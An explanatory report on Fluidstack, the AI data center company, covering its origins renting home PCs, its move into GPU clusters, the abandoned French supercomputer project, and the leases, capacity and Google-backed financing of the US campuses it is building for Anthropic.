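# Fluidstack and Anthropic's US data centers

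## What is Fluidstack, and how did it come to build data centers?

Fluidstack is a private company that builds and runs data centers for AI developers. Two Oxford students started it in 2017 to rent out other people's idle computers. It is now based in New York. Its main customer is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which chose Fluidstack in November 2025 for a $50 billion building program in the United States. Investors valued the company at $18 billion in September 2026, according to *Questa startup che aiuta Google a sfidare Nvidia ora vale 18 miliardi* (Martin, 2026).

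Fluidstack's main selling point is speed. Its website offers gigawatt data centers "delivered in months" and displays the logos of Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta. In November 2026 the company presented Blackbird, a modular design that it says can supply up to 400 megawatts of computing capacity in six months, a third or less of the usual construction time, according to ServerNews' *400 МВт за полгода* (2026). That pace is still a goal, and the company's website lists a smaller target, a 250-megawatt data center six months after breaking ground, among the challenges its engineers are working on.

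Trade writers call Fluidstack a neocloud, a cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips, unlike the general-purpose clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Most of the chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which are made mostly by Nvidia and used to train and run much of today's AI. Gardizy and Kruppa reported in *Google Ramps Up AI Chip Competition with Nvidia* that Fluidstack had also agreed to host Google's own AI chips, called TPUs (tensor processing units), in New York. A neocloud often gets its space through a colocation lease, in which the landlord supplies the building, power and cooling and the tenant installs the computers. Landlords usually state the size of such a lease in megawatts (MW) of critical IT load, which is the power available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overhead. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW.

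Fluidstack rents most of its buildings, power and chips, in large part from former bitcoin miners, according to *Fluidstack 60天内估值翻2.4倍至180亿美元，Jane Street领投15亿美元融资* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu. SiliconANGLE's *AI data center builder Fluidstack raises $830M at $7.5B valuation* (2026) calls the company a builder, but at these rented sites the landlord puts up the shell, and Fluidstack fills it with computers and runs them. Over about eight years, the company moved from other people's home PCs to other people's data centers, and then to its own machines in rented halls.

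### The founders

Published accounts differ on who founded Fluidstack. ITPro's *Is the future of business AI specialized services?* names César Maklary and Gary Wu. Preqin's investment database entry, *FluidStack Ltd*, also lists James Cox.

Companies House, the British company register, mostly settles who founded Fluidstack. It lists Peixian Wu, who goes by Gary, as a director from the day of incorporation, 28 September 2017, and James Edward Cox from 27 October 2017. Maklary became a director only in June 2022. Huxiu's account fits these dates. It says that Wu, an economics and management student who had taught himself to program, met Cox, a classicist, at Oxford. It also says that Cox dropped out in 2018 on a Thiel Fellowship, a grant for young people who leave university to start something, and that Maklary joined in 2020. So Wu and Cox founded Fluidstack, and Maklary, who has the title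 of co-founder, joined about three years later. Maklary has a degree in aeronautics from Imperial College London and, according to the profile on Wellfound, spent a year on a student placement in aerodynamics with the Formula 1 team Toro Rosso.

The register lists a fourth person, Reaal Khalil, whom later accounts omit. Khalil sat on the board from May 2018 to February 2020 with the occupation "Co-Founder".

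Cox left the board in April 2021 but seems to have kept a large stake. Endole's *Fluidstack Ltd*, a digest of the company's UK filings, shows that Cox and Wu remained "persons with significant control" until October 2023. Under UK law, that generally means someone with more than a quarter of the shares or votes.

### Renting out home computers

Mike McDonald, Fluidstack's vice president of product, told ITPro that the company began with "college kids trying to get access to GPUs". Research students and small laboratories waited in long queues for expensive chips at the big cloud providers, while gamers and internet cafes owned good graphics cards that sat unused for much of the week. The idea was a marketplace that would connect the two groups and earn the card owners some pocket money.

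In the early years, however, the service that the public used dealt largely in bandwidth. Asplund's *Fluidstack at $180M ARR* calls the original business an "Airbnb for bandwidth". It offered people $50 a month to turn their home computers into nodes of a content delivery network, which stores copies of videos and web pages close to viewers. The video site Dailymotion was a customer. The Budget Diet, a personal finance blog, described an additional offer of about $100 a month for owners of powerful PCs who let strangers play games on them remotely. *Powering the future of intelligence*, a timeline on an older version of Fluidstack's website, dates the company's first GPU to February 2020. If that is right, the familiar account that the firm began by renting out graphics chips in 2017 dates that business more than two years too early.

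The terms help to explain why growth was slow. Ctrl.blog's *Risks with renting your home PC to FluidStack for "up to $50/month"* reports that a host had to leave the PC switched on and idle for at least twelve hours a day, on a residential internet connection, and that Fluidstack paid once per home IP address, regardless of how many machines shared it. By default the host also agreed to "proxying", which let Fluidstack's business customers send their own traffic through the host's connection so that it looked like a household's. Large American internet providers, including AT&T and Comcast, forbid subscribers to resell their service, so a host could lose the connection. Some hosts also complained that streaming sites had blocked them.

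Demand was weak too. Huxiu reports that many researchers tried the GPU marketplace and gave up on it, and blames flaws inherent in the peer-to-peer model without listing them. One obvious flaw is that gaming PCs on household broadband cannot train a large model. Training requires many GPUs that exchange data constantly over very fast links and keep running for days or weeks, but household connections are too slow and owners may switch off their PCs at any moment. Fluidstack eventually dropped hosts that ran Windows and kept only GPU work on Linux machines. According to Ctrl.blog, it gave no notice and paid nothing to hosts who had not yet reached the minimum payout.

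### Whole clusters in professional data centers

Fluidstack's solution was to stop dealing with households. It says its first data center partner came in January 2021 and its first cluster for a training run in June of that year. A cluster is a group of servers wired together to work on one job.

The company was now a reseller. It rented blocks of GPUs from smaller cloud providers and from cryptocurrency miners who had bought chips and needed a use for them, then rented them to AI laboratories. It added mostly software and support. "Researchers don't know how to use bare metal GPU capacity," McDonald told ITPro, meaning servers without the software that makes a cloud convenient. Because crypto companies did not know how to build a cloud for AI either, Fluidstack supplied Atlas, a system that installs the operating software on each server, sets up the tools that distribute jobs among the machines,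 and lets engineers apply one customer's hardware fix to all the others.

Orders came quickly after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. By its own count, Fluidstack had 10,000 GPUs online across more than 50 data centers in January 2023, 70,000 in June 2024, and over 100,000 "under management" by February 2025. Most of the chips belonged to its partners.

Fluidstack's showcase project from this period was for Poolside, a startup that makes AI for writing software. Fluidstack's *Infrastructure for the Next Generation of AI* says the company helped Poolside deploy more than 2,500 GPUs within 48 hours, a figure that SiliconANGLE (2026) and others have repeated. Buying, shipping and wiring that many GPUs takes longer than two days, so the 48 hours almost certainly began with the servers already in a data center. If so, the achievement was configuring a few hundred bare-metal servers into a working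 cluster in two days, which might take other providers weeks. That is useful to a startup in a hurry, but it is a much smaller undertaking than constructing a building.

Mistral, the French developer of language models, had been renting clusters of 1,000 and 2,000 GPUs through Fluidstack when, by McDonald's account, it asked Fluidstack to "take this in house". Fluidstack worked with Dell and Nvidia to put 160 servers into a data center in Iceland and became Mistral's private cloud provider. This required colocation space, its own hardware and staff to run the machines, which is much closer to what Fluidstack does for Anthropic than to its marketplace business.

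### Customers and revenue

In its 2025 press releases, Fluidstack named four customers: Mistral, Poolside, Character.AI (which runs chatbots that play characters) and Black Forest Labs (which makes image generators). The Next Web's *FluidStack is in talks to raise $1B at an $18B valuation* (2026) adds Meta, whose logo also appears on Fluidstack's current website. The available sources name sites and partners for Mistral and give a cluster size for Poolside. For Character.AI, Black Forest Labs and Meta, they give little beyond the customer's name, with no contract value or number of chips.

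Fluidstack's revenue is better documented, at least up to 2024. The Next Web reports $1.8 million for 2022 and $66.2 million for 2024, a 37-fold rise. The filed accounts match the 2024 figure, with Endole showing turnover of £52.68 million, about $66 million at the year-end exchange rate. The best available figure for 2025 comes from Simplify, a jobs site that profiles employers.

| Year | Revenue | Basis |
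|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1.8 million | Press reports (The Next Web, Huxiu) |
| 2023 | £21.9 million, about $28 million | UK accounts, worked back from the 2024 increase (Endole) |
| 2024 | £52.7 million, about $66 million | UK accounts (Endole) |
| 2025 | About $200 million | Simplify; the same sum appears as a forecast in Huxiu |
| 2026 | $660 million | Forecast in an investor's memo (Huxiu) |

The chip counts look high next to these sums. McDonald mentions a price of $1 per GPU per hour at the cheap end of the market. At that rate, 70,000 GPUs in constant use would bring in about $610 million a year, about nine times what Fluidstack earned in 2024. The count probably includes many chips that partners offered through the platform but Fluidstack rented out only part of the time or not at all.

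The only published split of Fluidstack's revenue between the marketplace and dedicated clusters is an estimate by Asplund for the research firm Sacra. Asplund puts Fluidstack's annual recurring revenue, which is its revenue rate at one moment projected over twelve months, at $180 million at the end of 2024. The marketplace accounts for $68 million (38%) of this, at an estimated gross margin of 13%, and dedicated clusters, sold as "Private Cloud", account for the other $112 million (62%), at an estimated margin of 85%. In Private Cloud, Fluidstack installs its own GPUs in colocation space for a single large customer, who signs for two or three years and pays a quarter to a half of the price in advance.

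Those shares and margins cannot describe 2024 as a whole. They would have left Fluidstack with about 58 cents of each dollar after direct costs, whereas Simplify reports 11 cents for the year, close to Asplund's figure for the marketplace alone. Asplund also puts the average private contract above $100 million, so Fluidstack could have had only one such customer, or perhaps two or three if the average covers the whole term of the contract. Most likely, Fluidstack spent nearly all of 2024 reselling other people's chips, and one or a few very large dedicated contracts began around the end of the year. The balance sheet is consistent with this. According to Endole, total assets rose during 2024 from about £11 million to £124.5 million, of which £52 million was cash.

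I would not lean on the exact percentages in any case.

Sacra's company profile, *Fluidstack*, gives 2018 as the founding year and lists Maklary as chief executive, but Fluidstack's own pages list Wu in that role.

### The French supercomputer

Fluidstack had annual sales of a few tens of millions of pounds when it took on a €10 billion project in France. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Maklary signed a memorandum of understanding with the French economy minister, Eric Lombard, and the industry and energy minister, Marc Ferracci. Fluidstack said it would build an AI supercomputer with up to 1 GW of power. The €10 billion would pay for a first phase, which was to start operating in 2026 and eventually hold close to 500,000 chips, and the site would grow beyond 1 GW by 2028. RTE, which operates France's high-voltage grid, would quickly connect the site to a mostly nuclear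 power supply. President Emmanuel Macron said the agreement "embodies my ambition" and counted it toward a €109 billion national AI investment program.

A memorandum of understanding records an intention and usually doesn't oblige anyone to build. The company claimed only "strong interest" from its financial partners and named no customer for the gigawatt.

The site is in Bosquel, a village in the Somme between Paris and Lille, where local authorities selected Fluidstack as developer. Baxtel's *Bosquel Business Park (Hauts-de-France)*, a listing from when the authorities were looking for an operator, describes 33 hectares of available land and a possible 1.4 GW of power, but only 240 MW within two years. A full gigawatt would therefore take more than two years, even with RTE's priority treatment.

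This project was separate from the cluster that Fluidstack was setting up for Mistral at Bruyères-le-Châtel, 40 kilometers south of Paris, though some accounts treat the two as one. The Mistral cluster was due for delivery in 2025 at a site belonging to the French data center specialist Eclairion, and its designers planned for it to grow beyond 18,000 GPUs, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Fluidstack Delivers Europe’s Largest AI Supercomputer To Mistral AI In 2025*. That figure is under 4% of the number of chips planned for the national project.

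Fluidstack withdrew from both projects, as Bloomberg first reported on 18 March 2026. *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (The Energy Mag, 2026) relays the explanation that the company had won larger contracts in the United States and was moving its resources there. Construction at Bosquel had not begun, and the local authority reopened the site to other bidders.

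*Le Figaro* wrote of €10 billion evaporating to the benefit of the United States, as summarized in Ground News' *A Start-up Renounces the Installation of Its Supercomputer in France*. This somewhat overstates the loss, because Fluidstack had never shown that it had the money, and France soon found a replacement. In June 2026, a joint venture between the Japanese investment group SoftBank, which holds the majority, and the data center company Sesterce announced that it would develop and operate a 1 GW campus at Bosquel, according to the press release in StorageNewsletter's *Choose France Summit 2026* (2026). The new project keeps the site and size that Fluidstack had planned, but not the 2026 opening. The partners expect it to create 400 long-term jobs.

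France had offered land, low-carbon power and a president's backing. But The Energy Mag names the lack of long-term customer contracts as one of the main bottlenecks for such projects in Europe, and Anthropic's program provided such a contract.

### The move to New York

Fluidstack moved its headquarters from the UK to New York after its November 2025 agreement with Anthropic. In March 2026, Yahoo Finance's *Fluidstack abandons $11.5 billion French data center project for US expansion* described the move as under way and attributed it to a desire to be closer to American capital and to partners in AI and high-performance computing. By mid-April, The Next Web was treating the move as complete.

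The data centers themselves would also bring jobs to New York State. Sacra reports that the company projects about 1,100 there, but more than 800 are temporary construction jobs. The 300 permanent jobs would pay an average of $144,000 a year. Nearly half of the 247 openings that Simplify counted in October 2026 were in Austin, Texas, and some were for managers at a factory in Arizona. The British company that Wu registered in 2017 still exists, and the copyright line on the American-flagged website names Fluidstack Ltd.

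## What is Fluidstack building for Anthropic, and how much of it is running?

Fluidstack has taken space on four US campuses for computers that Anthropic uses or probably will use. The four should provide about 1 GW of critical IT load in total. In early November 2026, only one Fluidstack building was fully in service, at Lake Mariner in New York State, with a capacity of about 42 MW. Half of the next building had power.

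### The $50 billion agreement

On 12 November 2025, Fluidstack (2025) announced a $50 billion deal to build data centers for Anthropic in New York and Texas, with more sites to come. Fluidstack said it would design them around Anthropic's workloads and open them "throughout 2026". It expected the project to create about 800 permanent jobs and 2,400 construction jobs. If these totals include Sacra's job figures for New York State, a little over a third of the jobs would be there.

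The companies did not disclose the address or power capacity of any site, or say who would own the land, buildings or chips. They also gave no timetable for spending the $50 billion. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes it as spending over the next few years, so the promise for 2026 covered only the first sites.

Fluidstack spoke of "gigawatts of power", and whether $50 billion can buy that depends on whether the sum includes servers and networks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers, estimates the full cost of 1 GW of IT power at $38 billion. According to its *Methodology*, servers and networks account for $26 billion, and land, buildings and utility works for the other $12 billion. At those prices, $50 billion would pay for about 1.3 GW with servers and networks, or a little over 4 GW without them. The four known campuses fit the 1.3 GW figure better, and would leave room for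 a few hundred megawatts more.

### Who does what at a site

TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that now earns most of its revenue from AI tenants, owns and builds the Lake Mariner campus on the site of a former coal plant by Lake Ontario. Fluidstack rents, equips and runs three of the buildings, and Google has promised to cover its rent, up to a limit, if Fluidstack cannot pay. Google also designs the TPUs, and the American chip company Broadcom turns the designs into hardware and sells it. Anthropic uses the TPUs once Fluidstack has them running.

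At Abernathy, in Texas, Fluidstack is closer to being a developer than at any of the rented sites. It began the project as a joint venture with TeraWulf, which agreed in July 2026 to sell its 50.1% to a group of investors led by Fluidstack. Aligned Data Centers owns the land and is leasing it out for 25 years, and the contractor Hypertec is putting up the building, according to Baxtel's *Fluidstack: Abernathy Campus*.

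Google long kept its TPUs in its own data centers and rented them out through its cloud service. Fluidstack gave it a way to place them elsewhere. TeraWulf (2025) told its investors that Fluidstack signed three ten-year leases at Lake Mariner in August 2025 with Google's backing. Gardizy and Kruppa reported that Fluidstack would host TPUs in New York, which helped explain why Google would guarantee another company's rent, since the buildings would hold its chips. Google could then supply a large customer without first finding the land and power itself.

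That customer seems to be Anthropic. In December 2025 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, disclosed an $11 billion order from Anthropic, and according to press reports, Anthropic is putting these chips into the data centers it is building with Fluidstack. It is less clear who owns the chips. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres*, relays a Bloomberg report that Anthropic took a $35 billion loan to lease chips at five data centers, so a leasing company probably owns at least some of Anthropic's chips.

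### The sites

| Site and landlord | Critical IT load for Fluidstack | Target date | Status in November 2026 | Link to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner, New York (TeraWulf) | About 378 MW | In stages to March 2027 | One building in service, half of a second powered, a third under construction | Likely: Google chips in a state named in the announcement |
| Abernathy, Texas (group led by Fluidstack) | 168 MW | Second half of 2026 | Under construction | Inferred from the state and Google's backing |
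| Barber Lake, Texas (Cipher Digital) | 168 MW at signing, about 207 MW after an expansion | In stages, late 2026 to March 2027 | First halls due | Inferred; Cipher cites direct ties to an unnamed AI laboratory |
| River Bend, Louisiana (Hut 8) | 245 MW | First hall in the second quarter of 2027 | Not yet due | Public from the day of signing |
| Wythe County, Virginia | Not published | Not published | Construction has begun | None stated |

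River Bend is the only site where the parties named Anthropic when they signed. Hut 8, another bitcoin miner, presented the December 2025 lease as part of a larger partnership with Anthropic and Fluidstack. According to Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces $7 Billion Data Center Lease With Hut 8* (2025), Fluidstack also has a right of first offer on up to 1,000 MW more. Hut 8 must offer Fluidstack this expansion before looking for another tenant, but Fluidstack can decline, and the expansion depends on more power reaching the site. River Bend is in Louisiana, which was not in the November announcement, so the site may or may not count toward the $50 billion. The New York and Texas sites alone come to about 750 MW, or some $29 billion at Epoch AI's prices.

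Barber Lake is the hardest site to assess. NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026) reports that Cipher Digital, formerly Cipher Mining, extended the lease there from 10 to 20 years in the autumn of 2026. The first data halls are due between the last quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cipher Digital Q3 2026* (2026). Cipher signed the original lease with Fluidstack. But its chief executive, Tyler Page, told investors that the most valuable part of the new terms was a direct relationship with a leading AI laboratory, for which Cipher hopes to develop several data centers, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界's *Cipher Mining(CIFR.US)Q3电话会* (2026). The laboratory is probably Anthropic. It is unclear whether Fluidstack is still the tenant or now only runs the machines.

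The tenant at Barber Lake kept changing its requirements while Cipher was building, and the changes came to about $409 million. Page said that Cipher and its early tenants put speed first and signed leases before they fully understood the design. For new sites, Cipher wants 30% to 60% of the design finished before it signs a lease.

Abernathy was due in the second half of 2026, but Baxtel still lists it as under construction. It is a single-story building next to an Xcel Energy substation. Baxtel also reports that Fluidstack has begun work on a 99-acre campus called Solis Arx in Wythe County, Virginia, which could be for Anthropic, Meta or someone else.

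Both Texas sites seem unaffected by the state's main dispute over power for data centers. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, is sorting large requests for electricity into classes and expects to issue its first final rulings in December 2026. According to 24/7 Wall St., those rulings will determine how much of its pipeline of future sites Cipher can build. Barber Lake is not part of that pipeline, and already has a tenant and halls close to opening. Abernathy gets its electricity through the Southwest Power Pool, a neighboring grid outside ERCOT.

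### How much is running at Lake Mariner

The most detailed public estimate for any Fluidstack site is Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* (2026), last updated in mid-July. Epoch AI estimates that the campus has 100 MW of IT power in operation and computing power equal to that of 130,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It expects the campus to reach 436 MW and 1,046,000 H100-equivalents by March 2027.

Those totals overstate Fluidstack's part. TeraWulf owns the campus, although Epoch AI lists Fluidstack as the owner. TeraWulf rents the first two buildings to Core42, a subsidiary of the Emirati technology group G42. Subtracting the total at each stage of Epoch AI's timeline from the total at the next gives a figure for each building.

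| Building | Tenant | H100-equivalents | IT power | Opening date in Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Core42 | 72,000 | 58 MW | October 2025 and March 2026 |
| 3 | Fluidstack | 58,000 | 42 MW | May 2026 |
| 4 | Fluidstack | 396,000 | 168 MW | October 2026 |
| 5 | Fluidstack | 520,000 | 168 MW | March 2027 |

Fluidstack had about 58,000 H100-equivalents and 42 MW running in July 2026, less than half of the headline figures. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the operating building, including chips, at about $1.6 billion, or 3% of the $50 billion. All three Fluidstack buildings would cost about $14 billion.

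Epoch AI can estimate IT power from satellite images because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the cooling units that remove it usually stand on the roof or beside the building. Its analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and, where the image is sharp enough, count the fans on each. They then estimate the capacity of one unit using a statistical model built on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. To get the IT power, they multiply that capacity by the number of units and allow for heat from lighting and power supplies.

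Converting megawatts to computing power requires guessing which chips are used. Epoch AI infers the likely type from its data on which company owns which chips, and assumes that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. It divides the IT power by what one such chip draws, including its share of the server and network, to get the number of chips. It then multiplies that number by the chip's top speed and divides by the speed of an H100 to get the computing power in H100 equivalents.

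The cooling specifications alone could put the model's estimates off by up to a factor of two in either direction, but where Epoch AI had another figure to compare, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for a building estimated at 42 MW means a range of 30 to 59 MW.

The power figure for Lake Mariner is much firmer than that, because Epoch AI also used TeraWulf's own disclosures. TeraWulf reported 102 MW in operation and 336 MW under construction at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales* (2026), nearly the same as Epoch AI's figures. TeraWulf's older figure of 450 MW for the Fluidstack leases is higher, presumably because it includes cooling and other overhead. The images mainly helped with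 dates. In early March 2026 they showed three finished buildings, the unfinished shell of a fourth with 17 cooling units already on it, and the foundations of a fifth.

The computing figures are less certain, especially the projections. Epoch AI expects Building 5 to provide 31% more computing than Building 4 with the same power, and more than twice as much per megawatt as Building 3. It apparently assumes that each new building will get more efficient chips. If Buildings 4 and 5 only matched Building 3's computing per megawatt, Fluidstack's eventual total would be about 520,000 H100-equivalents instead of 974,000. Epoch AI also calls it only "likely" that the three buildings hold TPUs and that Anthropic uses them. Its evidence is a trade report about the chips and the announcement's mention of New York, so its page does not independently confirm Anthropic's link to the buildings.

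*What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026) reports that only two of Building 4's four halls had power and tenant equipment in early November, and that Fluidstack had not yet started paying rent on them. TeraWulf expected the other two by the end of the year. If the halls are equal in size, Fluidstack had about 126 MW powered at Lake Mariner, of which 42 MW was in full commercial use. The 126 MW would be 175,000 to 255,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the chips.

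TeraWulf had planned to deliver all three buildings in stages through 2026. Building 3 began to earn rent on 13 July, about two months after TeraWulf had said it would be switched on, and Building 5 is now due by the end of March 2027. Epoch AI had predicted Building 5's delay of about three months, based on the slow progress of Building 4 and on similar projects elsewhere. New York's governor has since issued an executive order on data centers, but TeraWulf said it would not affect the schedule at Lake Mariner, according to The Block's *TeraWulf’s HPC leasing revenue jumps 52%, widening lead over bitcoin mining* (2026).

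### Anthropic's deals without Fluidstack

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic arranged three large supplies of data center space in which Fluidstack has no visible part.

The clearest case is in Hawesville, Kentucky, because TeraWulf is the landlord there too. Anthropic signed a 20-year lease for about 401 MW of critical IT load, more than Fluidstack's three buildings at Lake Mariner combined. TeraWulf (2026) announced the lease on the same day as the sale of its Abernathy stake, and said it wanted to own its sites and keep "direct relationships with our customers". Google is supporting Anthropic's lease directly. TeraWulf and Google had learned at Lake Mariner how to house Anthropic's computers, and in Kentucky they did not need Fluidstack to sign for the building. Construction is at an early stage. Griffin reports that crews were driving piles in November and that TeraWulf planned to hand over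 the halls between late 2027 and the second quarter of 2028.

Nexus Data Centers is developing a 2,900-acre campus in Hubbard, Texas, about 70 miles south of Dallas. Dina (2026), in *A $1.3bn loan will help build a Texas data centre for Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic will be the main tenant, citing an unnamed Bloomberg source. The campus will have its own gas-fired power plant.

The third arrangement could replace more of what Fluidstack does. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, and funds run by the Australian investment manager Macquarie own a new company called Theseus Infrastructure. Theseus plans to develop data centers for Anthropic alone, operate them and lease them to it. As Dina points out, the partners have published no sites, sizes or dates.

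Anthropic evidently does not need Fluidstack to get a building, but it could still hire Fluidstack to install the chips and keep them running at Hawesville or Hubbard, where the leases are in Anthropic's name. The landlord's announcement might not mention such an arrangement.

Anthropic doesn't need Fluidstack for most of the computing it has today. Amazon's campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 MW of IT power in operation in November, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That is about eight times what Fluidstack had powered at Lake Mariner, and Anthropic also rents capacity from cloud companies. Fluidstack's share could grow somewhat as more sites open. If all four Fluidstack campuses serve Anthropic, their planned 1 GW would be about 30% of the combined capacity of those campuses, New Carlisle (1,925 MW when complete)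 and Hawesville. Counting Hubbard, Theseus and the rented cloud capacity would lower that share.

Fluidstack is more important than its share suggests because of the timing. Hawesville cannot supply Anthropic before late 2027, and Theseus has no announced site. Lake Mariner, Barber Lake and Abernathy are due to add roughly 700 MW by spring 2027, and a delay at any of them would leave Anthropic short of computers it had planned to use that year.

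### Blackbird

Fluidstack is responding to such delays by doing more of the work in a factory. Its Blackbird design, meant to deliver 400 MW in six months, divides a data center into blocks of about 10.5 MW, each with four rows of computer racks. A 400 MW site would need about 38 blocks.

ServerNews describes two main factory-made parts. A "compute module" encloses the racks, includes their power, cooling and network connections, and separates the servers' hot exhaust from the cool air going in. An "electrical skid" is a single platform with the switchgear and transformer that reduce the 35,000-volt supply to the 480 or 415 volts the modules take. Fluidstack makes the equipment in a plant of about 100,000 square meters in Glendale, Arizona, and intends to deliver it assembled and tested. On site, crews put up a steel frame with insulated metal panels around it.

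Blackbird saves time mostly by allowing work to be done in parallel. On an ordinary project, electricians and pipe fitters cannot start until the shell is up, and nobody can test the systems until they have finished. With Blackbird, the factory can build and test the modules while other crews prepare the ground. *Beyond Modular* (Vincent, 2026) describes the design as part of a wider shift of complexity from the construction site to the factory, alongside products from Siemens, Nvidia and others. The design takes any type of AI chip, though Fluidstack still adapts the power and cooling to each project. That might avoid some of the late changes that Cipher had to deal with at Barber Lake.

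Fluidstack may also need less equipment because it accepts more power interruptions. It designed the base module to have power 99.9% of the time, which allows almost nine hours of outages a year. A bank could not accept that, but a lab training a model can save its progress and restart.

A factory would not help Fluidstack get land, permits or a grid connection any faster, which was the slow part at Bosquel. The six months can only apply to a site that already has all three.

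There is no public record of a finished Blackbird data center, but Lake Mariner gives an idea of how much faster Fluidstack would have to build. Fluidstack signed for its buildings there in August 2025, and the last of them, with 168 MW, is due about 19 months later. Blackbird is supposed to deliver more than twice that capacity in six months, less than a third of the time, although the six months would start when site work begins, not when the lease is signed.

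## Who pays for the data centers, and who bears the risk?

Bond investors put up most of the money for the buildings that Fluidstack rents, and Google bears much of the risk that Fluidstack stops paying rent. Fluidstack has promised about $26 billion of rent on four campuses. It has raised only about $2.4 billion in equity and had $66 million of revenue in 2024, so bond investors would not have lent so much on its promise alone.

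### Why the landlords needed Google

TeraWulf expected to spend $8 million to $10 million per megawatt at Lake Mariner, according to its *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator. That comes to $2.9 billion to $3.6 billion for Fluidstack's three buildings. Anyone lending that much would depend on one tenant paying about $670 million a year, ten times Fluidstack's revenue in 2024.

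A lease from such a tenant is weak security. Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*, which reproduces the warnings in TeraWulf's annual report, explains that a bankrupt tenant may be able to reject its lease, and that US law caps the landlord's claim for future rent. TeraWulf's own income from bitcoin mining, which moves with the price of the coin, was not much better. Google's involvement changed what the landlord could offer a lender:

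1. Fluidstack signs a ten-year lease. It starts paying rent when the landlord completes the building, and it also pays for the electricity.
2. Google signs a backstop, its promise to cover Fluidstack's rent up to a limit.
3. The landlord's project company borrows against the lease and the backstop. Lenders can now look to Google's credit as well as Fluidstack's, so they lend more or charge less.
4. The landlord builds. Google's promise does not apply yet, so lenders rely on the landlord's commitment to finish and on other collateral.
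5. The landlord hands over the building and the backstop takes effect. The rent then covers the interest and, over time, the debt.

Even so, borrowing was not especially cheap. Cipher's project company at Barber Lake sold $1.4 billion of notes at 7.125% and planned to sell up to $333 million more for an expansion, according to Cipher Mining's *Form 8-K* (2025). The Abernathy project's $1.3 billion of notes pay 7.25%, according to Boardroom Alpha, a database of company filings. Both sets of notes fall due in 2030, years before the leases end. At the original rate per megawatt, four years of rent from the enlarged Barber Lake would come to about $1.5 billion before interest and running costs, so Cipher will almost certainly have to refinance. By contrast, King & Spalding, a law firm that worked on the River Bend project, describes that project's $3.25 billion of notes as investment-grade.

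### What Google gets, and what it owes

In return for the first Lake Mariner backstop, TeraWulf gave Google warrants to buy 41 million shares, about 8% of the company, at one cent each. Days later, Fluidstack took a third building. Google raised its backstop from $1.8 billion to $3.2 billion and received warrants for another 32.5 million shares, which brought its potential stake to about 14%, according to The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf, Fluidstack Expand AI Campus to 360 MW with Google’s $3.2B Backing*. Google could buy all 73.5 million shares for about $735,000.

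In September 2025, Google received warrants for 24 million Cipher shares in return for guaranteeing $1.4 billion. If the warrants were worth less than $430 million (31% of the guaranteed amount) when Google could first exercise them, Cipher had to make up the difference in shares or cash. The companies raised that minimum to $435 million in November.

Google probably cares more about selling chips. It internally estimates that future revenue from TPUs will far exceed the cost of its lease guarantees, according to 张's *谷歌表外担保规模9个月涨6倍至438亿美元，用“财务兜底”换TPU芯片订单*, which draws on reporting by The Information. The chips have separate financing, some of which Broadcom guarantees. Google's lease guarantees support the building, which at Epoch AI's prices accounts for only about a third of the cost of a working data center.

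TeraWulf filed the agreement for the first two Lake Mariner buildings with its *Form 8-K*. Under that agreement, if Fluidstack fails to pay or becomes insolvent, Google must choose within 30 days whether to pay a termination fee, which ends the lease, or pay the overdue rent and become the tenant itself.

Google can pay the fee and leave only if the first six years of the lease have passed or the installed equipment could use less than half the agreed power. Otherwise it must take over the lease. If Fluidstack has missed payments but is not insolvent, Google can also delay the decision by paying the missing rent while TeraWulf pursues Fluidstack for the money.

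Google's exposure at Lake Mariner could exceed the headline limit of $3.2 billion. If Google leaves, the contract limits its liability to the termination fee, but if it stays, it owes the rent as it falls due. Google would have a right to end the lease early, which may bring its cost back to around $3.2 billion, but the published version omits the terms of that right.

If Google pays the fee, it also receives a share of the TeraWulf subsidiary that holds the building. The share equals the fee divided by the total development cost. A $900 million fee on a $1.8 billion project, for example, would give Google half.

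### The four leases in numbers

Landlords advertise a lease's contracted revenue, the total rent they expect over the full term. Dividing that total by years and megawatts makes the leases easier to compare.

| Site | Contracted revenue | Term | Critical IT load | Average rent per MW per year | Google's backstop | Share of rent covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | $6.7 billion | 10 years | 360 MW | $1.86 million | $3.2 billion | 48% |
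| Barber Lake, original lease | $3.0 billion | 10 years | 168 MW | $1.79 million | $1.4 billion | 47% |
| Abernathy | $9.5 billion | 25 years | 168 MW | $2.26 million | $1.3 billion | 14% |
| River Bend | $7.0 billion | 15 years | 245 MW | $1.90 million | Rent for the full 15 years | About 100% |

Cooley, Fluidstack's law firm, published the Lake Mariner terms in *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025) and the Barber Lake terms in *Fluidstack Announces $3 Billion in Contracted Revenue* (2025). Paul, Weiss, which advised TeraWulf, published the Abernathy figures, and Hut 8 (2025) announced those for River Bend. These totals exclude optional extensions, which would raise Lake Mariner's total to about $16 billion and River Bend's to $17.7 billion.

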